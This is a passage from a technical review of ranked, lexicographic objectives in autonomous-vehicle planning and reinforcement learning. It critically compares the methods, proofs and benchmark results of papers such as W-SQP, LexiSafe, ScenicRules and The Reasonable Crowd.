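If each rule counts only as kept or broken, the number of possible results is finite, and a single score can rank them all exactly. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2023) uses such a score. The reward for keeping a rule is a number above 2 raised to a power that increases with the rule's importance. With a base of 3 and three rules, the rewards are 27, 9 and 3. A plan that keeps only the top rule earns 27, while one that keeps only the other two earns 12. This prevents lesser rules from together outweighing a more important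 one, as two could in Tůmová and colleagues' planner.

The method has two drawbacks. Severity affects the score only through a small extra term, so the score hardly distinguishes a light collision from a serious one. Gradient-based solvers also need a smooth function, so Veer and colleagues replace the jump between a broken rule and a kept one with a steep curve. A plan close to the boundary gets partial credit, and the exact order can fail there. Their planner first picks a promising candidate trajectory and then refines it with gradients. It produced about 7 to 10 plans per second in their road and intersection scenarios.

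### Weights that fade during the search

Penlington and colleagues use weights for a different reason. On a non-convex problem, the standard procedure may settle on a poor solution for the first rule before it has considered the others. Their method, Lexicographic Descent, minimises a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually reduces the weights on the lower-ranked ones towards zero as the solver runs. The lower-ranked rules can therefore influence the search early on, but the higher-ranked rules increasingly take priority.

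A two-variable problem shows the effect. The top rule is to minimise (*x*₂² − 1)², which is zero along two valleys, *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1. The second rule is to minimise the squared distance from (1, 2), so the best answer under the ranking is (1, 1), in the upper valley. If the solver minimises the top rule first, starting from the lower half, it can end up in the lower valley. It then can't reach the upper valley without temporarily violating the top rule.

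When the weights fade slowly, the second rule pulls the search into the upper valley in time. Penlington and colleagues tried three fading schedules from 10,000 starting points. The search reached the best answer from 2.5 per cent of the starting points with the fastest schedule, 73.5 per cent with a slower one, and all of them with the slowest.

Their convergence theorem is much weaker than this result. It shows that the search approaches points where no small step improves the top rule to first order. These points include poor local solutions and even the ridge between the valleys. They also derive a condition on the schedule. If it is not met, the lower-ranked rules may fade before they can influence the answer, but meeting it does not ensure success.

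They then compared Lexicographic Descent with the standard procedure in simulation, using five ranked rules and driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Both methods had 480 solver steps for each plan, so the comparison does not show which is faster. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations on every rule. In two scenarios the standard procedure got stuck on a poor solution, and the vehicle left the road and stopped.

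The harder test was a traffic jam in which another car cuts in. Lexicographic Descent moved into the free lane in 14 of 15 variants, while the standard procedure always stayed behind the queue. Penlington and colleagues judged the lane change preferable in 13 variants, because the two methods tied on the top three rules within a small tolerance and arriving on time ranked above keeping the lane. But the standard procedure does better when the averages are compared in order of priority. The average violation of the collision rule, which includes keeping clear of other vehicles, was about 70 times higher with Lexicographic Descent, though still small. Lexicographic Descent also left the car on the shoulder in one variant.

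### A weighted planner that usually meets the deadline

A month before the certificate paper appeared, the same research group at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, had published a faster planner that gives up strict priority. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a research prototype named W-SQP. They note that ranked quadratic programs can run a thousand times a second in robots, but that a car's nonlinear motion would require several slow solves at each step. W-SQP solves one problem. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers and penalises squared violations with these weights:

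- 100 million for safety;
- 100,000 for regulations;
- 100 for comfort;
- 1 for efficiency.

Hajieghrary and colleagues call this a priority bias, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. They chose squared penalties over absolute ones because the solver handled them more reliably.

Their numbers suggest that the exchange is usually small. Breaking the speed limit by 1 m/s for one step adds 100,000 to the objective. So does a safety violation of 0.032 m², which means coming about 5 mm closer to another vehicle than the required 3 m. The way W-SQP measures distance matters far more. It measures the 3 m between the vehicles' centres, so two 4.5 m cars, one behind the other, would already overlap at that distance.

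All rules in a tier also share one violation variable per step, and only the worst violation counts. If the car is 1 m over the edge of the road, the planner can bring it 17 cm closer to another vehicle than the limit allows without any further penalty.

The median solving time was 28 ms on a workstation, but the slowest solve took 5.74 s. When the solver was limited to 90 ms of processor time, the longest solve took 104 ms, and the solver ran out of time in 11.9 per cent of cases. An unfinished plan can be physically impossible, and in the worst case its next position was 15.5 m from where its controls would take the car. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore apply only the controls and let the vehicle model determine the position, which makes the motion possible but does not guarantee that an unfinished plan is safe.

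In 150 simulated Waymo scenarios, W-SQP complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 93.7 per cent for the recorded human drivers. Two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5 per cent. Although the averages were similar, W-SQP's compliance was 2.9 percentage points lower than the human drivers' for the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points lower for the speed limit. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of all vehicles.

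Hajieghrary and colleagues tested whether the unequal weights were responsible for the result by giving all four tiers a weight of 10,000. Average compliance on the 16 rules fell from 0.04 points below the human drivers to 0.91 points below. Raising all four weights to 100 million widened the gap to 1.03 points. Weighting safety above the other tiers helped even without a strict ranking, but penalising every violation more heavily did not.

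## Do learned policies keep safety first?

The planners described so far use a model of the road, the car or the driver, but a reinforcement learning program can work without one. It tries actions, records the rewards and uses them to estimate how good each action is in each state. Because these values are estimates, they can't establish that two actions are exactly tied or that a policy meets an exact limit.

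Suppose two manoeuvres each carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash, and the program has tried each 1,000 times. It will have recorded about ten crashes with each, but probably not the same number, so its two risk estimates will typically differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. Under a strict ranking, that chance difference decides the choice, and the lower-ranked objectives have no effect.

Learning can also cause harm, because the program learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. On a road, unlike in a simulator, this could injure someone.

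### Thresholds instead of ties

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. After every step, it moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The thresholded version, which goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári's 1998 work, keeps one table per objective:

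- The program caps each value at the threshold τᵢ for that objective (the last objective has none). The target for an update is min(τᵢ, *r*ᵢ + γ max *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)), where the maximum covers only the actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow.
- To choose an action, the program keeps those with the highest capped value on the first objective. All actions that reach the threshold tie.
- It compares the remaining actions on the second objective, and so on down the list.

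Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily bad, even when another policy meets the threshold in every state. Capping values at the threshold also biases the estimates. If the threshold is −0.2 and an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth −0.4, its average value of −0.2 meets the threshold, but a program that caps each outcome at −0.2 before averaging gets −0.3 and rejects the action.

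### An intersection in 2018

Li and Czarnecki dropped the cap and estimated the values with neural networks (deep Q-networks). In each state, their program keeps the actions whose values are within some slack of the best. This is the learning counterpart of lexicographic value iteration, and if the values were exact, the loss would have the same bound, the slack per state divided by 1 − γ. They trained with a slack of 0.2. If γ were 0.99, the bound would be 20, while the penalty for a collision is only 1, so the bound would give almost no protection against collisions.

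The program had four objectives, in this order:

1. rule out impossible lane changes, such as moving left where there is no left lane;
2. avoid collisions, with a penalty of 1 for hitting a vehicle or for being less than 3 s from hitting one and getting closer;
3. yield to vehicles with right of way, and turn from the correct lane;
4. drive smoothly and up to the speed limit.

Hand-written rules handled the first and last objectives, and the program learned the other two. It trained in the SUMO traffic simulator, at a crossing of a major and a minor road with random traffic. Li and Czarnecki compared it with a network that learned from a weighted sum, and with a ranked version that made a separate collision estimate for each of up to 32 nearby vehicles and used the most pessimistic estimate. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test episodes with each kind of violation.

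| Program | Collision | Failure to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, separate estimates | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The best program collided in 3.5 per cent of episodes on a ring road that it had not been trained on. Changing the weights did not help the weighted program much, though Li and Czarnecki accept that good weights may exist. At one stage in training the weighted program had fewer collisions, but only because it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for the traffic to clear.

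The best program crashed in about one episode in 28, even though only the check for impossible lane changes ranked above safety. The ranking determines which objective takes priority, but the program still has to predict collisions correctly. These figures come from small networks trained for at most 30 hours in 2018, so they don't show what current programs can do.

### What the convergence proofs require

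Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved in 2022 that a family of table-based methods converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof has five conditions:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- the rewards are bounded;
- either every discount factor is below 1 or every policy eventually ends the episode;
- the program tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace;
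- the tolerance within which two actions count as tied is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions.

For a car, trying every action in every state would include accelerating towards a pedestrian. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning. The theorem covers only the policy the program eventually settles on.

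They also call the condition on the tolerance quite strong, because a designer can't generally know the smallest difference in advance. They presumably mean the smallest difference above zero, since the condition read literally rules out exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never matter. For any other tolerance τ, they prove that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1. If the top objective counts each crash as −1, this allows up to ten more crashes per 100 trips than the safest policy would have.

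Steering angles and pedal positions vary continuously, so a car has too many possible actions to compare one by one. Policy gradient methods avoid that comparison by adjusting a neural network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. In the ranked version by Skalse and colleagues, the program learns lower-ranked objectives more slowly, and penalties hold higher-ranked ones near the level they have already reached. This version has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective method it builds on. For PPO, a popular method, the proof rules out remaining error only in the limit of infinitely wide two-layer networks.

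### A robot that never arrives

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu show how thresholds can fail on a simple task. A robot's first priority is to reach a goal in a maze, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. It receives a reward only at the goal.

In an example with invented numbers, the goal is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot is two moves from the goal with a bad tile in between. On the first objective, reaching the goal, moving forward has a value of 0.9, and bumping into a wall first has a value of 0.81. With a threshold of 0.8, both actions are good enough, so the second objective, avoiding bad tiles, decides and the robot bumps into the wall. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never reaches the goal. With a threshold of 0.95, neither action is good enough, so the robot takes the one with the higher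 value and drives over the bad tile.

Tercan and Prabhu use a maze with a route that avoids the bad tiles, but they argue that the threshold method cannot find that route. The method calculates each value on the assumption that the robot will head for the goal from the next step on, and the policy then breaks that assumption. Vamplew and colleagues had already found another failure, which occurs when the higher-ranked objective gives rewards along the way. The method does not track the rewards the robot has already received, so it cannot account for how much of a budget is left.

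The proposed remedy works on the policy's parameters instead of its actions. Suppose a policy has two parameters, safety improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and speed improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A step in the speed direction would reduce safety. Projecting the speed direction onto the directions that do not reduce safety gives (0, 1), which still raises speed. Real steps have a finite size, so even this direction can lower safety slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt it towards safety by an angle the designer chooses.

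They prove that small enough steps improve the current objective without lowering any higher-ranked one, until no sufficiently cautious direction is left. The proof assumes that every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, which is rarely true of a neural network policy. The program must also estimate the directions from sampled episodes.

Tercan and Prabhu counted a training run as successful if its policy succeeded in 90 of 100 test episodes. Seven of ten runs met this standard in a maze where avoiding bad tiles ranked first, but only four of ten did where reaching the goal ranked first. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

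### Faster projections

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, treat the projection as an optimisation problem. At each update, their program looks for the direction that reduces no higher-ranked objective and is closest to the one that would most improve the lowest-ranked objective. It uses Dykstra's algorithm, which satisfies one condition at a time and keeps track of its earlier corrections. In a task with one goal, this took 0.93 ms, against 18.3 ms for the fastest general-purpose solver in the comparison. With 100 goals, both took about three seconds.

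If the objectives conflict completely, the only permitted update is zero and learning stops. The program therefore draws a random number *N* before each update and considers only the top *N* objectives. If these allow no useful update, it drops the lowest-ranked one and tries again. As a result, high-ranked objectives are regularly trained without the lower-ranked ones.

Qiu and colleagues prove convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum, assuming smooth objectives, suitable learning rates and a limit on the step size. As printed, that limit is proportional to how much the step improves each objective. A projected direction often leaves a higher-priority objective unchanged, as (0, 1) does in the example above, which makes the limit zero. The paper also derives a lower bound on how much each update changes each objective, but the bound can be negative, so an update may still make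 safety worse.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 10-by-10 map. The program had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order. After a million training steps with each of ten random seeds, it completed every task with one goal, while the methods by Skalse and by Tercan and Prabhu failed to avoid the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues set out to show zero constraint violations, but their program's average score for staying on the map was 98, slightly short of perfect. They attribute this to continuing random exploration.

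### Limits on an average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy for a constrained MDP, in which an expected cost must stay within a fixed limit. Many methods use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that the algorithm raises when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers when it is below. If the lowest attainable cost is 5 and the limit is 10, a constrained method can accept a cost of up to 10 to get more reward, while a strictly lexicographic one must keep the cost at 5.

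The limit usually applies to an average and only after training has succeeded. Skalse and colleagues also cite methods that limit the value at risk or the average of the worst outcomes, and others that aim to stay safe during learning. A safety filter around the program can also restrict what it tries.

Offline learning avoids exploration by using only recorded data. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines it with ranked objectives. It first trains a policy to reduce the most important safety cost, then any further safety costs, and finally to earn more reward. The policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour throughout, because offline training provides no way to test unfamiliar actions. In the last phase, multipliers on the safety costs are meant to preserve what the policy learned earlier.

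For the version with one safety cost, Yang and colleagues prove that the expected cost after the safety phase exceeds the limit by at most an error term. Quadrupling the data halves this term, but it grows with the size of the network and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 40,000 at their discount factor of 0.995. Even a million recorded steps would only reduce that 40,000 to 40, before accounting for the size of the network. They acknowledge that such bounds may be loose.

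The proof requires the recordings to cover every situation that the learned policy reaches. Its safety bound applies to the policy before reward training, but the final policy has a bound only on its reward.

Yang and colleagues tested the program on 12 simulated robot tasks, with 250 trajectories each. The table compares it with two earlier methods on the two groups of tasks. A cost of 1 means the average cost equals the limit.

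| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium | Cost, Safety Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym | Cost, Bullet Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Yang and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 1, which allows violations in individual runs. LexiSafe met this limit on every task, with costs from 0.18 to 0.92. FISOR and LSPC-O also met it on every task, and their average costs were much lower. Under a strict ranking of cost before reward, both would rank above LexiSafe on these averages. LexiSafe ranks higher only because every cost below the limit counts as equally good.

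A separate test in the driving simulator MetaDrive compared phased training against a weighted sum. The weight on speeding was 1, and the weight on crashes was 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these weightings produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations. Phased training met the limits on both crashes and speeding, whichever ranked first. However, the weighted sum used fixed weights, while Yang and colleagues' LexiSafe adjusted its multipliers during training. Some of the advantage may therefore come from adjustable weights rather than the ranking.

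### Steering a robot after training

Some newer robots use generative policies, which turn random noise into a planned movement by refining it in small steps. Retraining such a policy for every customer would be expensive. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (September 2026), Jia and How leave the policy's network unchanged and adjust the movements it produces.

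In the main test, a delivery robot's first priority is to avoid terrain it can't cross, especially steps of 10 cm or more, and its second is to keep off lawns. The frozen policy proposes 16 paths. For each path, the method calculates a small change that would reduce driving on grass, then adjusts the change so that it doesn't increase the terrain cost. After 15 rounds of changes, the method keeps the paths whose terrain cost is close to the lowest. From these it selects the ones that cross the least lawn, and then those that make good progress.

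Jia and How prove that each update does not increase the terrain cost "up to first order", so a finite step can still increase it slightly. The guarantee covers only the predicted path, which a robot may not follow exactly. In a later test with a robot arm, the typical predicted movement was 315 mm, but the arm moved only 98 mm. They had to fit a correction before the steering worked properly.

They ran 60 simulated deliveries three times with each method. The table gives averages per set of 60, except the distance on lawns, which is per delivery. The weighted sum is the one with the least lawn driving of the three they tested in full.

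| Method | Arrivals | Distance on lawns | Deliveries without lawn | Failures at a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| Ranked selection only | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 23.3 | 9.0 |
| Weighted sum | 50.7 | 6.34 m | 23.0 | 5.7 |
| Ranked steering and selection | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 2.0 |

Ranked steering added almost 10 m to the average drive, and the robot still crossed grass in about 11 of 60 deliveries. Twelve of the 180 steered deliveries failed. In three of them, the robot drove into an area that looked good locally and could not climb back onto the pavement. Each small change followed the ranking, but the method could not check whether the robot could still reach its destination.

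On simulated tasks with a robot arm, a tuned weighted sum of the objectives did as well as ranking them. Jia and How expected this because costs vary little between these tasks, whereas in delivery tasks a long route can cross far more grass than a short one. The ranking was easier to tune. In an obstacle course, it kept its full success rate for any setting from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum worked well only with a weight near 1.

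### What a thousand episodes can show

In Li and Czarnecki's test, the program with the 3.6 per cent collision rate crashed in 36 of 1,000 episodes. Allowing for chance, its true rate in that simulator is probably between 2.5 and 5 per cent. That range is narrow enough to show that it crashed less often than the program with a rate of 10.9 per cent.

Estimating the rate of rare crashes takes far more data. A program that completes 1,000 episodes without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million episodes without a collision.

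The same problem affects the ranking. Suppose one manoeuvre causes a crash in 1 of 10,000 attempts and another in 2 of 10,000. The program would have to try each manoeuvre about 235,000 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With far fewer attempts, luck largely determines which one it ranks as safer.

A simulator can supply those attempts, but only for events it can represent. In the version of SUMO that Li and Czarnecki used, cars change lanes instantaneously, so a collision halfway through a lane change can never occur.

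## Who decides the ranking, and what if it is wrong or incomplete?

All of these methods need somebody to supply and rank the objectives. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli, 2024) treats it as obvious that avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to a lane, but says that the exact structure of the full hierarchy is unknown. A planner can follow its ranking perfectly and still behave badly because the designer forgot an objective or chose an order that suits some roads but not others. Other people may also think the order is wrong.

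### Harm that the model leaves out

A robot whose model covers only its route and travel time will cross a puddle at full speed, even if the water soaks somebody nearby. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) ranks the assigned task first and minimising such side effects second. The robot does not initially know the penalties for these effects. Slack limits how much of the task's expected reward the robot may give up to avoid side effects.

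The robot gathers feedback, learns a penalty that it can apply to similar situations, and then plans again. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback:

- The robot asks about randomly chosen actions and receives the exact penalty for each.
- A person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions. A strict person rejects every harmful action, a lenient one only those with severe effects.
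- A person watches the robot carry out its plan, stops it before an unacceptable action and names a better one.
- A person demonstrates the task a few times, and the robot treats every difference from its own plan as a sign of harm.
- The robot tries random actions 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time and observes the penalties.

The robot learns how bad an effect is only from the first and last kinds. With the others, it assigns the same fixed penalty to every action it believes is harmful, so under strict approval it treats splashing an empty pavement and splashing a pedestrian alike. Corrections cover only the path the robot already takes, and its new plan may lead somewhere nobody has checked. Exploration gives exact penalties, but the robot has to cause the harm to learn about it.

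One of the three test domains is a grid with puddles. Each move carries a penalty of 1 at high speed or 2 at low speed. Crossing a puddle at high speed also carries a side-effect penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The robot learned on a 15-by-15 grid and was then tested on five new layouts. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that side effects fell significantly overall. The method works only if the harm depends on features already in the robot's model, so a robot that does not record pedestrians could not learn that splashing near them is worse.

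They also show how to find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The planner solves the task twice, once with every action allowed and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in expected reward. Suppose the quickest path costs 20 and crosses three puddles, one of them with a pedestrian beside it. If slowing down for all three raises the cost to 23 and no detour is cheaper, the robot needs a slack of 3. With a slack of 2 and exact penalties, it slows down for the pedestrian and splashes through one of the other two puddles. With no slack, it splashes the pedestrian too, because slowing down there would add 1 to the cost.

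Raising the pedestrian penalty from 10 to 10 million would not change that last result, because a second-ranked objective can never use more than the slack. This order may be acceptable for splashed water, but not for injuries. If every way of completing the task causes harm, the method returns an infinite slack and prompts the user to choose a value. The robot still does the task, with less harm where the slack allows it.

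### When the order depends on the place

The 2015 lexicographic MDP lets the ranking change between groups of states, but the designer must define the groups. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) instead assigns each state a context based on features such as the type of road. The context determines both the order of the objectives and the rewards.

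Their example is a semi-autonomous car. In a busy urban area, pedestrian safety ranks first. On a highway, travel time ranks first because pedestrians are rare. In a construction zone, avoiding uneven surfaces ranks above pedestrian safety, though a road worker might disagree with that order. The designer sets all three orders and also ranks the contexts, in case a place belongs to more than one.

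The planner works in four steps:

1. It computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere.
2. It combines the policies, so that each state uses the action from its own context's policy.
3. It checks whether the car can reach its destination from every state.
4. If not, it recomputes the policies of lower-ranked contexts while keeping those of higher-ranked contexts fixed. It starts with the lowest-ranked context involved and includes higher ones only if the problem persists.

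The third step is necessary because sensible policies can conflict. The highway policy might send the car into the city to save time, and the city policy might send it back to the highway to avoid pedestrians, so the car would go back and forth forever.

Rustagi and colleagues claim that the fourth step always produces a conflict-free policy if one exists. But they call a policy conflict-free if the chance of arriving is above zero from every state, so a policy that reaches the destination once in 100 trips would qualify. The fourth step optimises each context's own ranking without requiring the car to arrive, so if the only remaining way to the destination scores badly on a context's top objective, the resulting policy may still keep the car circling. As printed, the algorithm returns its last policy even if the final check fails.

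They tested the planner on a warehouse robot, a semi-autonomous taxi adapted from the 2015 driving example, and a simulated underwater robot that collects samples near coral. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 model, adapted to several contexts | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Contextual planner without step 4 | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
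| Full contextual planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full planner with inferred contexts | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

In the last row, the planner inferred which context applied in each state from ten routes driven by a simulated expert. The designer still supplied the order for each context. For each state on a route, the planner kept the contexts whose policies would have chosen the expert's action, and if several were equally likely, it picked the highest-ranked one. In the taxi test, it assigned some contexts wrongly and the taxi often failed to arrive. The check in step 3 still found no conflicts in those policies, because it requires only that the chance of arriving be above zero.

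Rustagi and colleagues also compared the methods by their worst result on any objective, and the full planner with known contexts did best in all three domains. That measure treats the objectives as equally important, so it does not show whether the planner followed their ranking.

In five trials with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in an indoor warehouse model, the full planner performed well on all objectives. Without the fourth step, the robot did not reach its goal. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the contexts and assigning an order to each raises ethical questions that the planner cannot settle.

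### Finding out which order applies

Robots sometimes start without knowing their context. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026) consider a team of underwater robots that should put coral first in one area and energy use first in a strong current. A single robot cannot tell the two areas apart, so several have to form a ring around a crevice and take measurements together.

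Their planner first sends groups of robots to the landmarks that can rule out the most contexts. Once only one context remains, it plans each robot's path using that context's order of objectives. The path search comes from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025). It treats collisions between robots as a hard constraint and compares the remaining costs lexicographically.

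In the underwater and warehouse simulations, teams of five robots identified the context within 20 steps, while two earlier methods took 60 to 80. In a test with five physical robots, planning took less than 6 seconds in total, compared with 40 to 120 seconds for other combinations of methods. The planner assumes that the context never changes, that somebody has marked the landmarks in advance, and that an observation is either correct or uninformative. The driver monitor in Wray and Zilberstein's 2015 model was wrong a quarter of the time, and one such error could make the whole team certain of the wrong context.

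In the warehouse, such a mistake could affect people, because keeping out of human zones ranks first when people are about but last when the warehouse is backlogged or congested. In a 2025 paper, the same three researchers gave a different order for a warehouse, which they used as an example of a clear priority, with human safety first, delivery time second and energy third.

### What experienced drivers preferred

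For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues created 92 simulated traffic scenarios with a total of 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and chose the one with the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

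Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing these choices. It ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, and with vehicles second. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because one car passed too close to a vehicle on its left and the other too close to one on its right. On the rest, it agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 78.9 per cent of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the choices, reached 82.3 per cent. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1 per cent of the time.

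Some of the rulebook's errors were on the 180 pairs that divided people, where the majority was no larger than 60 per cent. But on 763 other pairs, more than 90 per cent of participants agreed, and the rulebook's choice differed from theirs on about 13 per cent of them, even with a small decision tree to handle the pairs it left unranked. These disagreements made up roughly a quarter of its errors.

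In one such pair, the first car passes far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook places staying on the correct side of the road strictly above clearance on the right, so the first car ranks higher, but all 14 participants preferred the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data.

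In another pair, all 14 participants rejected the lane change that the rulebook favoured. The rulebook favoured it because it required so much space around a pedestrian on the pavement, not because its rules were in the wrong order. Other pairs showed that the experts had left out a rule about giving way at crossings.

The learned models made a different kind of mistake. When a car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, 29 of 34 participants preferred hitting the vehicle, and the rulebook ranked the outcomes the same way. The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although it matched the participants more often overall. An average over all pairs counts this error no more than a disagreement about lane position.

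Helou and colleagues note that the videos did not always make clear whether a collision had occurred. The scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. What looks reasonable on a screen may differ from what is safe, so these judgements are better evidence about public expectations than about risk.

### Nineteen rules in seven groups

Real cars already make choices of this kind. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the Tesla's move as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

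The ScenicRules benchmark has 19 rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. By default, rules critical to safety come first, followed by compliance with the road layout, rules that enhance safety, being predictable to others, and precautions against future risks. Progress and passenger comfort rank lowest, so the default order would count against the Tesla.

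Users can change the order. They might rank progress above compliance with the road layout for an ambulance on duty, or rank precautions higher for a car with weak brakes.

The default order agreed with the Reasonable Crowd judgements 80.9 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the earlier rulebook misjudged pairs on which people almost all agreed.

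They then gave each scenario its own order, with the most critical safety rules still at the top, and agreement rose to 86 per cent. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order favours swerving to give them more room, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Moving predictability up the order fixed this case, although a rule about who is responsible might fix it more directly.

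Chang and colleagues appear to have chosen each scenario's order using the same judgements they scored it against. With only about 18 pairs per scenario, some of the gain may be chance. Even so, an exhaustive search found no order that scored above 86 per cent, so the remaining mismatches must come from something else, such as the wording of the rules, their strictness or disagreement among the participants. Rewording the rule about the correct side of the road so that it applied only to the centre of the car, instead of its whole outline, changed 69 preferences.

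They also used the benchmark to test two simple driving programs in the MetaDrive simulator, one that follows a set path and one that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The tests covered 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 based on accident reports from California, with 30 variations of each chosen to provoke failures. The score runs from 0, for no violations, to 1, for breaking every rule. Breaking one rule adds more to the score than breaking all the rules ranked below it.

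| Scenarios | Path follower | Learned program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The learned program did slightly worse in ordinary traffic and much better in near-accidents. The score follows the ranking within a single run, but an average over many runs does not. A program that crashes once and otherwise drives perfectly can get a better average than one that never crashes but often breaks lower-ranked rules. The scores are also a poor guide to either program's failure rate on a real road, because the search was designed to find failures.

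### Ethics as costs and constraints

Philosophers distinguish consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, from deontology, which judges it by rules or duties. Gerdes and Thornton match these views to the two parts of an optimal control problem. The cost function weighs results, as in consequentialism. A constraint works like a duty because it must hold even when breaking it would lower the cost. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that neither framework is enough by itself, so the engineer has to decide which principles become costs and which become constraints.

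Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to vehicle control in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. MPC suits the approach because it already uses both costs and constraints. The same mathematics can express different moral views. *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, bases an MPC design on principles of Protestant ethics, with clear rules and predictable motion intended to earn trust.

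Some researchers have proposed ranking road users and reducing the collision risk to each group in that order. If pedestrians ranked above cyclists with no slack, the car would increase the danger to a cyclist by any amount to reduce the danger to a pedestrian even slightly. Few people who agree that pedestrians deserve priority would accept that trade-off.

### The car that never leaves its parking space

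The main objection to strict ranking, which the cyclist example illustrates, is that it forbids every trade-off, however favourable. Suppose a car ranks minimizing the probability of a fatal crash first and reaching its destination second. At the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate, one in a million per hour, a half-hour trip carries a risk of one in two million. The risk while parked is practically zero, so the car stays parked. A car a thousand times safer would have a risk of one in two billion and would still stay parked, as would any car whose driving risk had not been removed entirely.

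For the same reason, the car would not drive a passenger who is having a heart attack to hospital. The designer could add the harm from a late arrival to the first objective, but would then have to weigh one risk of death against another within that objective.

One solution is to compare only plans that reach the destination, as Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner does, but then the planner can't reject a trip that is too dangerous.

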